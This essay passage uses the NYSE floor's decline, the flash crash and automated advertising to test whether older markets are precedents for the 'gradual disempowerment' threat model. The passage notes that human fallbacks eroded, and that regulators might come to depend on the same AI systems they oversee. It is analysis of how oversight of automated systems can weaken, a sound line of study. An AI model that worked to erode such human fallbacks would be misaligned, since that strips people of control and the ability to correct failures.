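His argument makes it harder to use the older markets to judge how likely gradual disempowerment is. If outcomes depend on who organises and which laws exist, two cases aren't enough to estimate a rate. They also aren't a fair sample, since people discuss these markets because automation went so far in them. An estimate would also need cases where people tried to delegate decisions and stopped, or took them back.

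### Slow delegation, then sudden failure

The trading floor emptied over many years while investors' costs fell, and the average figures showed no sign of the coming flash crash. A spread can narrow year after year even if almost nobody is willing to buy on one afternoon in a decade. The gains and losses also go to different people. Many investors save a dollar or two on every $10,000 they trade, whereas one person who was selling Procter & Gamble shares during the crash lost $17,000, according to Hayles.

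The gradual move of trading to faster exchanges had also weakened the NYSE's human fallback, a slower mode for shares whose prices moved too quickly. Brokers' programs could easily bypass it because about two-thirds of American trading now took place elsewhere. That would have been much harder a few years earlier, when the NYSE still handled most trades. No customer acted unreasonably by choosing a faster exchange, but their combined choices meant that the NYSE floor could no longer slow the market, though it formally kept the power to do so. This is the closest either market comes to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

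Regulators restored the power to halt trading within months by making every exchange pause a share at the same time. It helped that the crash was brief, obvious and expensive for firms that could complain effectively. Advertising never had a comparable sudden failure, and its harms lasted for years before anyone measured them. When people delegate control slowly, a sudden failure can therefore be better than unnoticed harm, if it shows them what they have lost while they can still act.

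Whether the older markets are a precedent for gradual disempowerment depends on institutions outside those markets. Investigators took almost five months to explain a crash that lasted minutes, but they did not depend on the programs they were investigating. Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to weaken together, in which case regulators might rely on the same AI systems as the traders they supervise. A failure in those systems could both stop the market and leave regulators unable to work out why.
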